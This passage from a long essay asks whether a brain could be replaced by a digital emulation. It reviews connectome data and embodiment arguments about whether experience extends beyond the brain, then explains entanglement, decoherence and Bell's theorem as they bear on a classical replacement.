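| Human | Tiny samples from patients | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

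Even these figures overstate the field's progress. The broadest recordings take between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to detect individual spikes, and usually last minutes or hours. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time.

The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. But an image of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Computing speed is a smaller obstacle than memory. A single advanced graphics chip is fast enough to run a simplified mouse brain, but the simulation would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest such chip has 288 gigabytes.

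A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Most maps don't show which receptors and ion channels each cell has, and most models omit the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions. Because of such gaps, every neuron in Eon Systems's virtual fly has the same firing threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs, and propose to answer it by collecting every kind of data from the same few worms, fish and flies.

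They leave questions about consciousness out of their review, and none of the results above directly addresses those questions. Researchers judge a model by whether it predicts neural activity and behaviour, and a model could do so whether or not it had experience. But the work on small animals could test McLean's argument. If a worm model without ATP predicts the worm's responses as well as a model that includes it, then the simpler description is closed enough, at least for a worm. That result would not refute Milinkovic and Aru, who could accept every prediction and still say that the computer had calculated a continuous process without containing one.

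## Whether experience depends on the body and its surroundings

The makers of the worm and fly models treat an animal's body only as a source of signals to the brain and a means of carrying out its commands. Premise 3 allows this, since under it whatever lies outside the replaced part matters to experience only through the inputs it sends. Some philosophers and neuroscientists reject the premise because they think the living body, or even the things a person sees and touches, can be part of an experience. Their arguments concern the coupling between the brain, the body and its surroundings, and would apply equally in a world without quantum mechanics.

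### Causes and constituents

A *cause* of an experience helps bring it about, whereas a *constituent* is part of what it consists of. An oven is a cause of a cake, and flour is a constituent. *Spreading the Joy?* (Clark, 2009) gives the example of a television transmitter, which controls the picture on your screen from moment to moment but is not part of the machinery that produces it. If a recording supplied the same signal, the picture would be the same.

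Suppose you dream of an oak tree and later see one in the park. The dream may draw on trees you saw years ago, but no tree is part of it. In the park, light from the oak reaches your eyes and sets off activity in your brain. If the oak is only a cause of your experience, the same brain activity would have given you the same experience with no tree there, and a vivid enough dream could be exactly like seeing one. If the oak is part of the experience, seeing it is a relation between you and the tree, and no dream could be the same kind of event, however similar it seemed. Philosophers called naive realists hold this second view of perception.

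Dreaming of a tree doesn't require a tree to be there, but seeing one still might, so comparing the two experiences doesn't settle whether experience depends on the surroundings. As Clark points out, some experiences don't involve the auditory cortex, but nobody concludes from this that hearing doesn't require it.

What an experience is about is distinct from the machinery that produces it. If you think that the beach is far away, your thought is about something outside your head, but the machinery that produces it may all be inside. Some critics of premise 3 claim that the machinery of experience extends into the body and the world. Others place the machinery in the head, but say that what an experience is like depends on what it is about, and that what it is about depends on facts outside the head.

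### Perceiving as something people do

In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) describes perceiving as a way of acting. His model is a blind person who perceives a cluttered space bit by bit, through the skilled movement of tapping around it. He thinks vision works in much the same way. Nearly all the cells in your eye that respond to colour are close to the centre of the retina, yet the whole scene looks coloured. Noë's explanation is that the colour of any part is available to you with a flick of the eyes, just as a document on a distant server is available from your desktop. If he is right, your experience depends on the scene and your ability to explore it, as well as on your brain.

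Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley found support in devices that let blind people "see" through their skin. A camera on the person's head controls a grid of small stimulators on the back or tongue. At first the person feels only touches. After learning how moving the camera changes the pattern of touches, the person begins to report something more like vision, and ducks when a ball flies towards the camera. Hurley and Noë argued that this experience is like seeing because movement changes what the person's senses receive in the same distinctive way as it does for sighted people.

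Clark replies that the movements may only train the brain, and that brain activity might be enough for the experience once training is over. Even if the pattern of movement explains why the experience is visual, the world need not be part of the mechanism that produces the experience. Similarly, the shape of a lock explains the shape of its key, but the lock is not part of the key. Prinz (2006), in a review of Noë's book, also concludes that the link between vision and action is causal. Both replies seem right as far as the evidence from these devices goes.

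Noë also argues from the premise that experience takes time, like a dance or a game. Some experiences might require a sequence of brain states that can occur only while the brain is interacting with the right things. For instance, rolling wine over the tongue might be the only biologically possible way to produce the experience of its exact flavour. Noë would then count the wine and the tongue as part of the physical basis of that experience.

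Clark considers this the most promising argument for extending experience beyond the brain. He compares the surroundings to a conductor without whom an orchestra could not play quite the same way. But a conductor makes none of the sound, even if the orchestra needs one, so the wine could be necessary for the experience without being part of it. The argument is even weaker against a digital replacement. Perhaps no living brain could go through the right sequence of states without wine, but engineers could put a computer through the same sequence without any wine by feeding it recorded inputs.

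### What a vat would have to supply

According to Ned Block, nothing outside the brain is a constituent of experience. He argues that Hurley and Noë mistake causes of experience for constituents of it. In his view, a brain in the right state would have the experience even if it had formed by chance from drifting particles and had no body. The usual illustration is a brain in a vat, like the one in Dennett's story, but with a computer in place of the body. If the computer sends the brain the signals the body used to send, the person is supposed to notice no difference.

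Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) argue in *Embodiment or Envatment?* that the vat would have to supply more blood, or a substitute, wherever neurons become more active, and keep oxygen, glucose and dissolved salts within narrow limits. The brain's needs at each moment depend on its own activity, much of which arises spontaneously, so nobody can schedule the supply in advance. The brain also controls its own supplies. It can raise blood glucose by prompting the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, and the cortisol then acts back on the brain. The vat would therefore need a substitute for these glands.

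Supplying the brain with sensory signals would be just as hard. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012) describe a device that would stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move the eyes. The number of possible movements grows so fast that nobody could store all the right responses beforehand. They conclude that the brain would have to control working sense organs, and that any adequate vat would therefore be a substitute body. This body could be made of unfamiliar materials, but it would have to maintain itself and regulate its own interactions with the outside world.

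This suggests that the usual brain-in-a-vat story is too simple, but it does not show that the body is a constituent of experience. A brain may need a pump that responds to it from moment to moment and still be the only thing that has the experience. Following Hurley, Thompson and Cosmelli allow that experience might depend only on brain states, even if nobody could ever separate those states from states of the body. But they claim that if the brain and the body cannot be varied independently, scientists should look for an explanation in the whole organism.

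That reasoning is less persuasive for a digital replacement, which can be separated from its body. The computer needs electricity instead of glucose, and engineers can save its state, disconnect it and run it again on recorded signals, so they could do the test that is impossible with a living brain. The result would not settle the dispute, because the computer would report the same experience whether or not experience depends on the body.

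Thompson and Cosmelli also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. Even if the stomach went through all its usual states, it would not be digesting anything. The comparison works only if experience is like digestion, which by definition happens to food. For Block, experience is more like the stomach's contractions, which could occur without food.

A better argument concerns what makes a creature conscious at all. Prinz has objected that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks the contents of experience, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that experiments that look for such cells compare one content with another, such as a face and a house, in people who are already awake. Being awake depends on structures deep in the brain that also regulate the body and exchange signals with its glands and immune system.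 This is a good reason not to assume that a copy of the visual cortex alone would see. But a replacement for the whole brain would include those structures, so the argument applies to it only if the rest of the body is also a constituent of experience.

### Speed as a reason to draw the line at the brain

Clark agrees with Block, but does not use the brain in the vat to defend that view. Suppose the brain has lost the area that detects motion, but still experiences motion because the vat does that area's work. This doesn't show that the area played no part in the experience before it was lost. In the same way, a vat that does everything a body does cannot show that bodies are unnecessary, and a vat that does less is not a fair test.

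Clark's own argument starts from some theories in which conscious experience requires groups of neurons to fire together to within a few thousandths of a second. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond too slowly to take part. Clark compares the body to the wall of a room, which lets through the low notes of the music next door and blocks the high ones. If experience depends on this fast activity, the body and the world can drive it, but it happens only in the nervous system.

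Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye far faster than the brain can build up coordinated activity, so the body does not slow every signal down. They add that fast brain activity could be a necessary part of perceiving without being all of it. Clark's argument also depends on a theory of consciousness that may be false, and he concludes only that the machinery of experience is probably in the head.

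If he is right, the boundary could move. Vold argues in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that limits on speed will not last as technology advances, and Clark restricts his conclusion to ordinary people in 2009. He allows that a fast enough connection between a brain and a machine might extend the physical basis of experience. A digital replacement could have such connections from the start. Its boundary would then depend on which parts exchanged signals quickly enough, and some of those parts could be outside the skull.

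### Tracking the world, and Swampman

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Michael Tye rejected premise 3 for a different reason. They held that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. When you see a ripe tomato, for example, the redness you are aware of is a property your experience represents the tomato as having. They still had to explain how a brain state comes to represent redness.

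Dretske argues that experience depends on history. A fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol in a tank because people gave it the function of indicating that amount, and it can be wrong if the needle sticks. In Dretske's view, evolution gave your senses their functions by favouring ancestors whose inner states indicated useful things about the world. Two brains could therefore be physically identical but differ in experience, because their states had acquired different functions.

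The hard case for this view is Swampman, a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson's body nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on this view none of its states has a function. Dretske accepted that Swampman would therefore have no experience, and would feel no pain even if he stubbed his toe and swore.

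Many people find it unbelievable that Swampman would have no experience. Dretske could reply that they are assuming experience depends only on what is in the head, which is the point in dispute. Tye avoided the consequence by holding that a state represents red if red things would cause it under the right conditions, even if the creature has no ancestors. Swampman's states would respond to red things as Davidson's did, so Swampman can see red. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance has the same implication, because Swampman shares Davidson's functional organisation.

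Noë considers a similar duplicate, which comes into existence all at once with a brain just like his. He says it would have no experience at that instant, because experience takes time and depends on interaction with the surroundings. Unlike Dretske, he doesn't require a long past, so the duplicate might begin to have experiences as it explored. Clark replies that a larger accident could produce a whole sequence of brain states instead of a single one, and that the sequence might be enough for experience.

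On Dretske's view, a digital replacement has a stronger claim to experience than Swampman, because it matches the original by design. Engineers installed each circuit to do what certain neurons did, so it could be said to take over their job, as a new fuel gauge takes over from a broken one. But Dretske distinguished the jobs people give to instruments from those that arise naturally, and thought experience required natural ones. His followers would have to decide whether a circuit can inherit a natural job from the neurons it replaces. That is easier to believe if the neurons are replaced gradually in a living person than if a new copy is switched on in a laboratory.

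### Dreams and disconnected brains

Sleep provides some evidence about how much experience depends on contact with the world. A sleeper who hardly responds to the bedroom may still dream of a crowded street. Dreams also occur outside REM sleep. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. The sleepers reported a dream after 34 per cent of awakenings in one study and 45 per cent in the other. After another 33 to 39 per cent, they felt that they had been dreaming but could recall no content, and after 22 to 28 per cent they reported no experience.

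Dreams are strong evidence against the idea that every experience requires a matching object in the world at the time. But they don't show that a brain could have experiences without a body, because a dreamer's heart is still beating, hormones still reach the brain, and years of waking life have shaped the dream's content.

A more extreme possibility is an *island of awareness*, a conscious brain or piece of brain that receives nothing from the outside world and cannot act on it. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether such islands exist. Candidates include brains kept alive outside the body, brain tissue grown in laboratories, and cortex isolated in living patients by an operation for severe epilepsy. In this operation, called a *hemispherotomy*, surgeons disconnect a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it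 in the skull with its blood supply. The patient stays conscious through the other hemisphere and cannot report anything that happens in the isolated tissue.

Brain scans give some support to the idea that the isolated side might be conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found that, in two children, networks on the isolated side were still active together. A program that sorts scans by level of consciousness matched the pattern to that of patients in a minimally conscious state.

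Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, compared 26 patients with 24 healthy people. They studied the *default-mode network*, a set of brain regions that becomes more active when people remember, plan or daydream. Only eight patients had enough undamaged tissue for the researchers to test the isolated hemisphere. In those eight, activity in parts of the network still rose and fell together much as it did in healthy people, although the usual opposition between the network and some other regions was weaker. Bauer and colleagues consider the network's activity necessary for consciousness, but say it does not show that consciousness is present. Colombo and colleagues give it even less weight as evidence, because such networks can persist in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia, and can break down during vivid psychedelic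 experiences.

Colombo and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before surgery and again about 7 to 35 months afterwards. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. Afterwards, slow waves of less than two cycles a second became prominent over the isolated cortex. The team also measured how steeply signal strength drops from low to high frequencies, a drop that is usually steeper when people are unconscious. It became steeper on the isolated side in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated side resembled deep non-REM sleep, while the connected side resembled wakefulness.

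These results are evidence against rich, waking experience in the isolated cortex, but they don't rule out experience altogether. People sometimes report dreams on waking from deep sleep, and some people with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss small areas of wakeful activity. Colombo and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as consistent with absent or reduced awareness.

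The operation also cut the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem, which help to keep it awake, so its sleep doesn't show that a cortex needs contact with the world to stay awake. Colombo and colleagues think that losing these connections is the main cause of the slow waves, partly because the connected hemisphere also lost its links to the other side and stayed awake. The children aren't a counterexample to functionalism either, because the isolated cortex no longer worked as it had before. A replacement cortex may need the signals that keep a cortex awake, even if it doesn't need to sense its surroundings.

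### The temperature of an emulated room

If the surroundings are emulated too, the replacement may lose touch with the world in another way. Abram Demski describes a thought experiment he credits to his collaborator Sahil. You are lying in bed, moving the blankets and opening a window to stay comfortable. Without your knowledge, an alien intelligence scans you, your room and perhaps the whole Earth, molecule by molecule, and runs a perfect emulation on a computer. If the computer overheats, it will fail and your copy will stop. But the copy doesn't know the computer exists, so it keeps adjusting emulated blankets in an emulated room.

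Sahil concludes that the copy has lost the ability to look after itself. Its thoughts about temperature are about emulated temperature, and acting on them won't cool the machine that keeps it running. Sahil sees a program's independence from its hardware as a lost connection between a mind and what sustains it.

Demski raises a similar problem for someone with artificial neurons. If she falls ill, doctors who don't know about the neurons might order an MRI scan that damages them. She can protect herself only if someone tells her about them, but then she will think and act differently from the person she would have been. So anyone who says that the replacement changes nothing must either assume that she is never told, which leaves her at risk, or accept that it changes how she thinks and acts.

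Demski thinks this exposes an easily repaired flaw in some arguments for digital minds. If someone tells the copy about the computer, it can distinguish the temperature of its emulated room from the temperature of the hardware and take care of both. Sahil expects that to be harder than Demski does, though not impossible. Telling the patient about her chips need not stop them from matching her original brain. The news is a new input, and a good replacement will react to it as her original brain would have.

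A commenter on Demski's account objected that emulated temperature matters to the copy in the same way that real temperature matters to you. If the emulation is accurate, cold will slow the copy's emulated cells, the copy will shiver and reach for a blanket, and it will die within the emulation if it gets too cold. Another commenter suggested that copies of him might already be living in simulations, where they could still defend themselves by working out who was running them and why.

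The thought experiment shows that a perfect emulation can be ignorant of what it most needs to know to survive, but not that the copy feels no cold. People with phantom limbs feel pain in a foot that no longer exists, so a feeling can outlast the thing it seems to be about. The copy's experience would be in doubt only on a further assumption, such as Dretske and Tye's view that the character of an experience depends on what it represents. Even then, the copy's states track an emulated temperature that affects it just as real temperature affected you, and Tye could count that as representing warmth.

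The case is harder for Thompson and Cosmelli, who see consciousness as part of how a living body keeps itself going. The copy's body keeps itself going within the emulation, but the computer's power supply and cooling system are what physically keep the emulation running. Thompson and Cosmelli would have to say which of these facts matters.

### What each view requires of the replacement

For Block and Clark, the surroundings matter to experience only through the signals they send, so a virtual kitchen would do as well as a real one if the signals at the nerves matched. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, an online discussion of an emulated mind with no outside connections, assumes that such a mind needs an emulated environment. On Block's view, it needs one only as a source of signals, and dreams suggest that it might sometimes need very few.

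Thompson and Cosmelli think experience requires a body. The surgeon's patient still has hers, but besides moving its muscles, the computer must manage her hormones and blood sugar as her brain did, even though it uses no sugar itself. A robot body might also meet their requirement, since it concerns how a body is organised, not what it is made of. A virtual body probably would not, because they say a brain in a vat would need real sense organs, which could be artificial but not virtual.

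Naive realists, and Noë in his stronger statements, hold that experience also requires a real world. On this view, someone with a computer in her skull in place of her brain can still see her own kitchen, but if she moved into one of Marchal's emulated environments, she could at best experience an emulated kitchen, however similar it seemed.

On Dretske's view, experience requires the right history, which better sensors or software cannot supply. A replacement could match the original in every present detail and live in the same house, yet he would say it lacked experience if its states had never acquired the right functions. Gradually replacing only the brain has the best chance of satisfying him, and it keeps the body and surroundings that the other critics of premise 3 require. A new copy built in a virtual room can be counted on to satisfy only those who accept the premise.

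## Quantum entanglement and what a replacement must reproduce

A brain is both coupled to its surroundings and quantum-entangled with them. If a surgeon replaces the brain with a computer, no sensor can restore that entanglement. Whether the patient has lost anything depends on what the entanglement was doing, which quantum theory lets us work out fairly exactly with a little mathematics.

### Superposition

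A polarising filter, like the ones in some sunglasses, passes light that vibrates in one direction and absorbs light that vibrates at right angles to it. Light comes in indivisible units called photons. When a photon polarised at 45 degrees meets a vertical filter, either the whole photon passes or the filter absorbs it, with equal chances.

A photon polarized at 45 degrees is in a *superposition* of vertical and horizontal, which is different from being one or the other without anyone knowing which. If someone turns the filter to 45 degrees, every such photon passes, whereas only half would pass from a random mixture of half vertical and half horizontal photons. The superposition and the mixture can still give the same results in other tests, such as one with a vertical filter.

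Physicists write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for two states that some measurement can tell apart with certainty, such as vertical and horizontal. A superposition has the form *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where *a* and *b* are numbers called amplitudes. The *Born rule* says that a measurement finds 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|². Two superpositions matter below:

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2  and  |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

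The *0/1 test* is the measurement that tells |0⟩ from |1⟩. For either |+⟩ or |−⟩, it gives 0 and 1 equally often. A different measurement, the *complementary test*, tells |+⟩ from |−⟩ with certainty, like the filter at 45 degrees.

In the lecture notes *Quantum information*, Scarani (2009) considers superposition the essence of quantum physics. A superposition is physically related to the states that make it up, which Scarani contrasts with adding the velocities of cars. The velocities of a car going east at 80 km/h and a car going west at 80 km/h add up to zero, the velocity of a parked car, but the parked car has no physical relation to the other two.

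### Entanglement and the reduced state

In classical physics, the Earth and the Moon pull on each other constantly, yet at any moment each has its own position and velocity, and a list of these describes the pair completely. Coupling leaves each with a state of its own. Scarani points out that quantum systems are different. When two of them interact, usually only the pair still has a fully definite state. An example is

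(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

where the first digit in each term refers to one system and the second digit to the other. No pair of separate states adds up to this. If one system were in *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ and the other in *c*|0⟩ + *d*|1⟩, the pair would be in

*ac*|00⟩ + *ad*|01⟩ + *bc*|10⟩ + *bd*|11⟩

The |01⟩ term disappears only if *a* or *d* is zero, which also removes |00⟩ or |11⟩. Unentangled states are so rare that a joint state picked at random would almost certainly be entangled.

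Someone who can test only one of the systems can predict the results from its *reduced state*, without knowing the whole joint state. The reduced state is like the totals a researcher gets from a table of married couples' survey answers by adding up the wives' answers and ignoring the husbands'. *The Mathematics of Entanglement* (2016) shows that it gives the right probabilities for every measurement on that system alone. The proof uses the Born rule, so using the reduced state to justify that rule would be circular, as *On the relationship between the POVM framework and the no-signaling hypothesis* (2026) points out. The results below therefore follow from standard quantum theory, which experiments support, and not from logic alone.

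### Why a warm brain is always entangled

*Quantum Decoherence* (Schlosshauer, 2019) uses the double-slit experiment to explain how an object becomes entangled with its surroundings. Particles pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits and build up a striped pattern on a screen. The stripes appear because each particle is in a superposition of passing through both slits, and the two parts interfere. If air molecules bounce off the particle on its way, the stripes fade even if nobody looks at the molecules, because a molecule flies off differently depending on which slit the particle was passing through.

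If |*s*₁⟩ and |*s*₂⟩ are the particle's states at the two slits, and |*E*₁⟩ and |*E*₂⟩ are the matching states of the air, the joint state is

*a*|*s*₁⟩|*E*₁⟩ + *b*|*s*₂⟩|*E*₂⟩

The strength of the stripes depends on the overlap between |*E*₁⟩ and |*E*₂⟩, written ⟨*E*₂|*E*₁⟩. The size of the overlap is 1 if the air is in the same state either way and 0 if some measurement on the air could reveal with certainty which slit the particle used. In many models the overlap shrinks exponentially. If each collision reduced it by 1 per cent, a thousand collisions would leave less than 0.005 per cent of it. The stripes fade as the overlap shrinks, and this loss of observable interference is called *decoherence*.

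Decoherence is extremely fast for anything large enough to see. Schlosshauer gives estimates for a dust grain a hundredth of a millimetre across, in a superposition of two positions one grain's width apart. Ordinary air would destroy the interference between the two positions in about 10⁻³¹ seconds. Without any air, photons at room temperature would destroy it in about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, and the few molecules left in the best laboratory vacuum would take about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Photons alone would take about 12 days to decohere a large molecule, but air would still do so in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

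Air and light constantly strike your skin and eyes. Little light gets inside the skull, but warm water molecules and charged atoms jostle every cell there, and the tissue absorbs and emits heat radiation. Each part of a brain therefore becomes entangled with its neighbours and, through them, with the room.

Decoherence doesn't have to disturb the brain in the ordinary sense. For a one-gram object in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, interference disappears roughly 10⁴⁰ times faster than the object loses energy to its surroundings. Decoherence also affects some superpositions much more than others. Most forces depend on distance, so an object's surroundings soon become correlated with its position, and superpositions of different positions decohere first. This is why sugar molecules are found in left-handed or right-handed forms and not in superpositions of the two. A neuron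 that has just fired differs from one that has not in the positions of a great many charged atoms.

The surroundings also hold many copies of the facts that survive decoherence. *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (2010) calculates that the photons scattered by an ordinary object decohere it and carry away a huge number of redundant records of its position. You see a cup by catching a few of those photons, and someone across the table sees the same cup by catching others.

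### One brain record and one particle

Suppose a record in your brain is 1 if you saw a flash of light and 0 if you did not. To keep things simple, suppose also that the record is entangled only with a single particle outside your head. Their joint state is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, with the record's digit first.

To find the record's reduced state, multiply the joint state by its mirror image, in which the brackets point the other way:

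½(|00⟩⟨00| + |00⟩⟨11| + |11⟩⟨00| + |11⟩⟨11|)

Then remove the particle by comparing its digit in the two halves of each term. If the digits match, keep the term and delete the particle's digit. If they differ, drop the term, because |0⟩ and |1⟩ have no overlap. What remains is

ρ = ½|0⟩⟨0| + ½|1⟩⟨1|

This description also fits a record that someone set to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, so no test on the record alone can distinguish the two cases. Even the complementary test gives + and − equally often in both.

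Now suppose that a physicist in another city has the particle. If she performs the 0/1 test on it, she will find the record in |0⟩ half the time and in |1⟩ half the time, should she later check, so ρ is unchanged. If she performs the complementary test instead, the record ends up in |+⟩ or |−⟩ with equal chances, and its state is

½|+⟩⟨+| + ½|−⟩⟨−|

Written out, |+⟩⟨+| contains the cross terms |0⟩⟨1| and |1⟩⟨0| with a plus sign, and |−⟩⟨−| contains them with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves ρ again. If she instead changed the particle's state without measuring it, its |0⟩ and |1⟩ would become two other states that still had no overlap, so the cross terms would again disappear.

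Ding and Sabry (2026), in *The Bell experiment, monadically*, give a short general proof. If ψ is the joint state, *P*ᵢ stands for result *i* on the particle and *Q*ⱼ for result *j* on the record, the chance of getting both results is ⟨ψ|*P*ᵢ*Q*ⱼ|ψ⟩, whichever measurement comes first. The particle must give one result or another, so the *P*ᵢ add up to the identity, which changes nothing, and

Σᵢ ⟨ψ|*P*ᵢ*Q*ⱼ|ψ⟩ = ⟨ψ|*Q*ⱼ|ψ⟩

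The right-hand side does not depend on which test the physicist chose. This is the *no-signalling theorem*, which *No-signaling, dynamical independence, and the local observability principle* proves for general operations on one part of a pair. According to *Agents, subsystems, and the conservation of information* (2018), the theorem holds for any two distinct quantum systems, even if they touch.

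Existing entanglement is therefore not an input the engineers have overlooked, unlike the alcohol in Dennett's story. The physicist could affect you by phoning to say what she found or by sending the particle back to hit you, but both are forms of coupling, and a suitable sensor can pick them up.

### A classical bit in place of the record

Suppose that the surgeon reads the record and stores its value as a classical bit in a computer. Over many repetitions of the operation, the bit and the particle are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, so their joint state is

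½|00⟩⟨00| + ½|11⟩⟨11|

We can compare this with the original using the *correlation* between the two systems' results. If a result of 0 or + counts as +1 and a result of 1 or − counts as −1, the correlation is the average product of the two results. It is 1 if the results always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they agree half the time.

In the 0/1 test, the correlation is 1 before and after the operation. If you remember seeing the flash, the computer will have that memory afterward, and it will still match the outside evidence.

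In the complementary test, however, the operation reduces the correlation from 1 to 0. The original joint state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 equals (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2, so the record and the particle always agree. After the operation, the pair is in either |00⟩ or |11⟩, and in both cases each system gives + or − at random, independently of the other. The surgeon has destroyed a correlation that a physicist with access to both systems could have detected.

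But a real brain record is not entangled with only one particle. Suppose that a single air molecule has also interacted with it, so that the joint state is

(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

with the molecule's digit last. Removing the molecule by the same rule as before gives

½|00⟩⟨00| + ½|11⟩⟨11|

This is exactly the state the surgeon's classical bit produced. One untracked molecule had already reduced the correlation in the complementary test to 0 before the operation. The classical bit therefore gives the same results in every test on the record and the particle.

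The missing correlation still exists, but it now involves all three systems. The same joint state can take the form

½[(|00⟩ + |11⟩)|+⟩ + (|00⟩ − |11⟩)|−⟩]

If the complementary test on the molecule gives +, the record and the particle will always agree in that test, and if it gives −, they will always disagree. Someone who knew the molecule's result in each run could sort the runs into two groups and find a perfect correlation in each. Schlosshauer mentions that physicists recover interference this way in *quantum eraser* experiments, which use pairs of entangled particles. To do it with a brain, they would have to catch and test every molecule and photon that carried a trace of the record, and missing even one would spoil the result.

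A test on all three systems could therefore distinguish the brain's record from the surgeon's bit. But the computer soon becomes entangled with the air and circuitry around it, so the patient is no less entangled than before.

A classical bit still differs from an entangled record in what ρ means. The bit has one value all along, like the glove on its way to Oslo, and ρ only expresses someone's ignorance of that value. Schlosshauer warns that the reduced state of an entangled record can't be read this way, because the record has no definite state of its own to be ignorant of. How much this matters depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. It hardly matters to QBists, for example, who treat a quantum state as a set of personal expectations. Someone could claim that experience requires an entangled record, but that would be an odd requirement, since no instrument in the patient's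 head could detect whether it was met.

### Bell's theorem

The perfect agreement between the record and the particle in the 0/1 test is no more mysterious than the match between two gloves in a pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) notes that popular accounts often present such agreement as "spooky action at a distance", although John Bell showed that simple models without any such action reproduce it. He found how entanglement differs from these models by comparing several tests.

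Imagine two players, one in Oslo and one in Lima, who cannot communicate during a round. Each receives a question, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and answers +1 or −1. *E*(*a*, *b*) is the average product of their answers when Oslo's question is *a* and Lima's is *b*. The *CHSH score*, named after the four physicists who introduced it in 1969, is

*S* = *E*(0,0) + *E*(0,1) + *E*(1,0) − *E*(1,1)

To score well, the players should agree unless both questions are 1, and then they should disagree.

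Suppose that they arrange their answers in advance, with Oslo giving *f*₀ or *f*₁ and Lima *g*₀ or *g*₁. Then

*S* = *f*₀(*g*₀ + *g*₁) + *f*₁(*g*₀ − *g*₁)

If Lima's two answers are the same, the second bracket is zero and the first is ±2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is ±2. Either way, *S* is 2 or −2, so changing the plan from round to round, even at random, cannot raise its average above 2.

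Players who share entangled particles can do better. Let *Z* be the 0/1 test and *X* the complementary test. Oslo uses *Z* for question 0 and *X* for question 1. Lima uses two tests that lie halfway between them, (*Z* + *X*)/√2 and (*Z* − *X*)/√2. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, *Z* on one side has a correlation of 1 with *Z* on the other, *X* has a correlation of 1 with *X*, and *Z* has none with *X*. The first three terms of the score are therefore each 1/√2, the last is −1/√2, and

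*S* = 4/√2 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

This is the most that quantum mechanics allows. Prearranged answers win at most 75 per cent of rounds, and entangled particles win up to about 85 per cent.

Experiments have found scores above 2 since the 1970s, and in 2015 they did so while closing the two main loopholes at once. These were that a signal might have passed between the two sides in time, and that the detectors might have missed an unrepresentative share of the particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further assumptions one could still reject, including that each measurement has a single outcome, which many-worlds theorists deny, and that the choice of questions is independent of the state of the particles.

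*Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling* (2026) gives 4 as the highest possible score without Bell's locality assumption. Players could reach it by phoning each other. Ding and Sabry describe hypothetical devices that would also reach 4, even though neither player could use them to send a message. The rule against signalling therefore doesn't explain why quantum mechanics can't exceed 2.83.

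The table applies these tests to the brain record and the particle. The scores are for the settings described above.

| Record and particle | Correlation in the 0/1 test | Correlation in the complementary test | CHSH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled only with each other | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Classical bit in place of the record | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Also entangled with an air molecule that nobody tests | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

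Changing the settings can raise the score in the last two rows to 2 at most. Once air has touched the record, a Bell test on the record and the particle cannot distinguish your brain from a computer either.

### Three ways to connect a computer to a quantum world

Whether Bell's theorem is an obstacle to replacing a brain with a classical computer in a quantum world depends on how engineers connect the computer to that world.

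In the surgeon's case, the computer has physical detectors, which may be the patient's own eyes. Suppose she plays in Oslo with a real entangled particle. She chooses a test, the detector performs it, and the computer stores the answer as an ordinary bit. Her answers and those from Lima can score up to 2.83, because the particles and detectors produce correlations that no prearranged plan could. The computer only has to record the results, as ordinary computers already do in Bell experiments.

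If the engineers also emulate the surroundings, there may be no real particles. A single classical program can still produce the right scores if it represents both sides together. Ding and Sabry wrote such a program. It stores four amplitudes for the pair, draws one player's answer at random with the correct probability, updates the joint state to fit that answer and then draws the other's. It scored 2.82 with 20,000 rounds for each combination of questions. The emulated players exchange no messages, but the second answer depends on a shared state that the first answer has changed, so the result is consistent with Bell's theorem.

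Simulating entanglement can take enormous computing resources. Scarani explains that the numbers of states multiply when systems combine, so a joint state of *n* two-state particles has 2*ⁿ* amplitudes. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ of them, and 300 need about 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Where decoherence has occurred, a programmer can avoid most of this computation by picking one of the possible outcomes with the right probability and discarding the rest. Only things that stay in delicate superpositions, such as a quantum computer in the emulated room, require the full computation.

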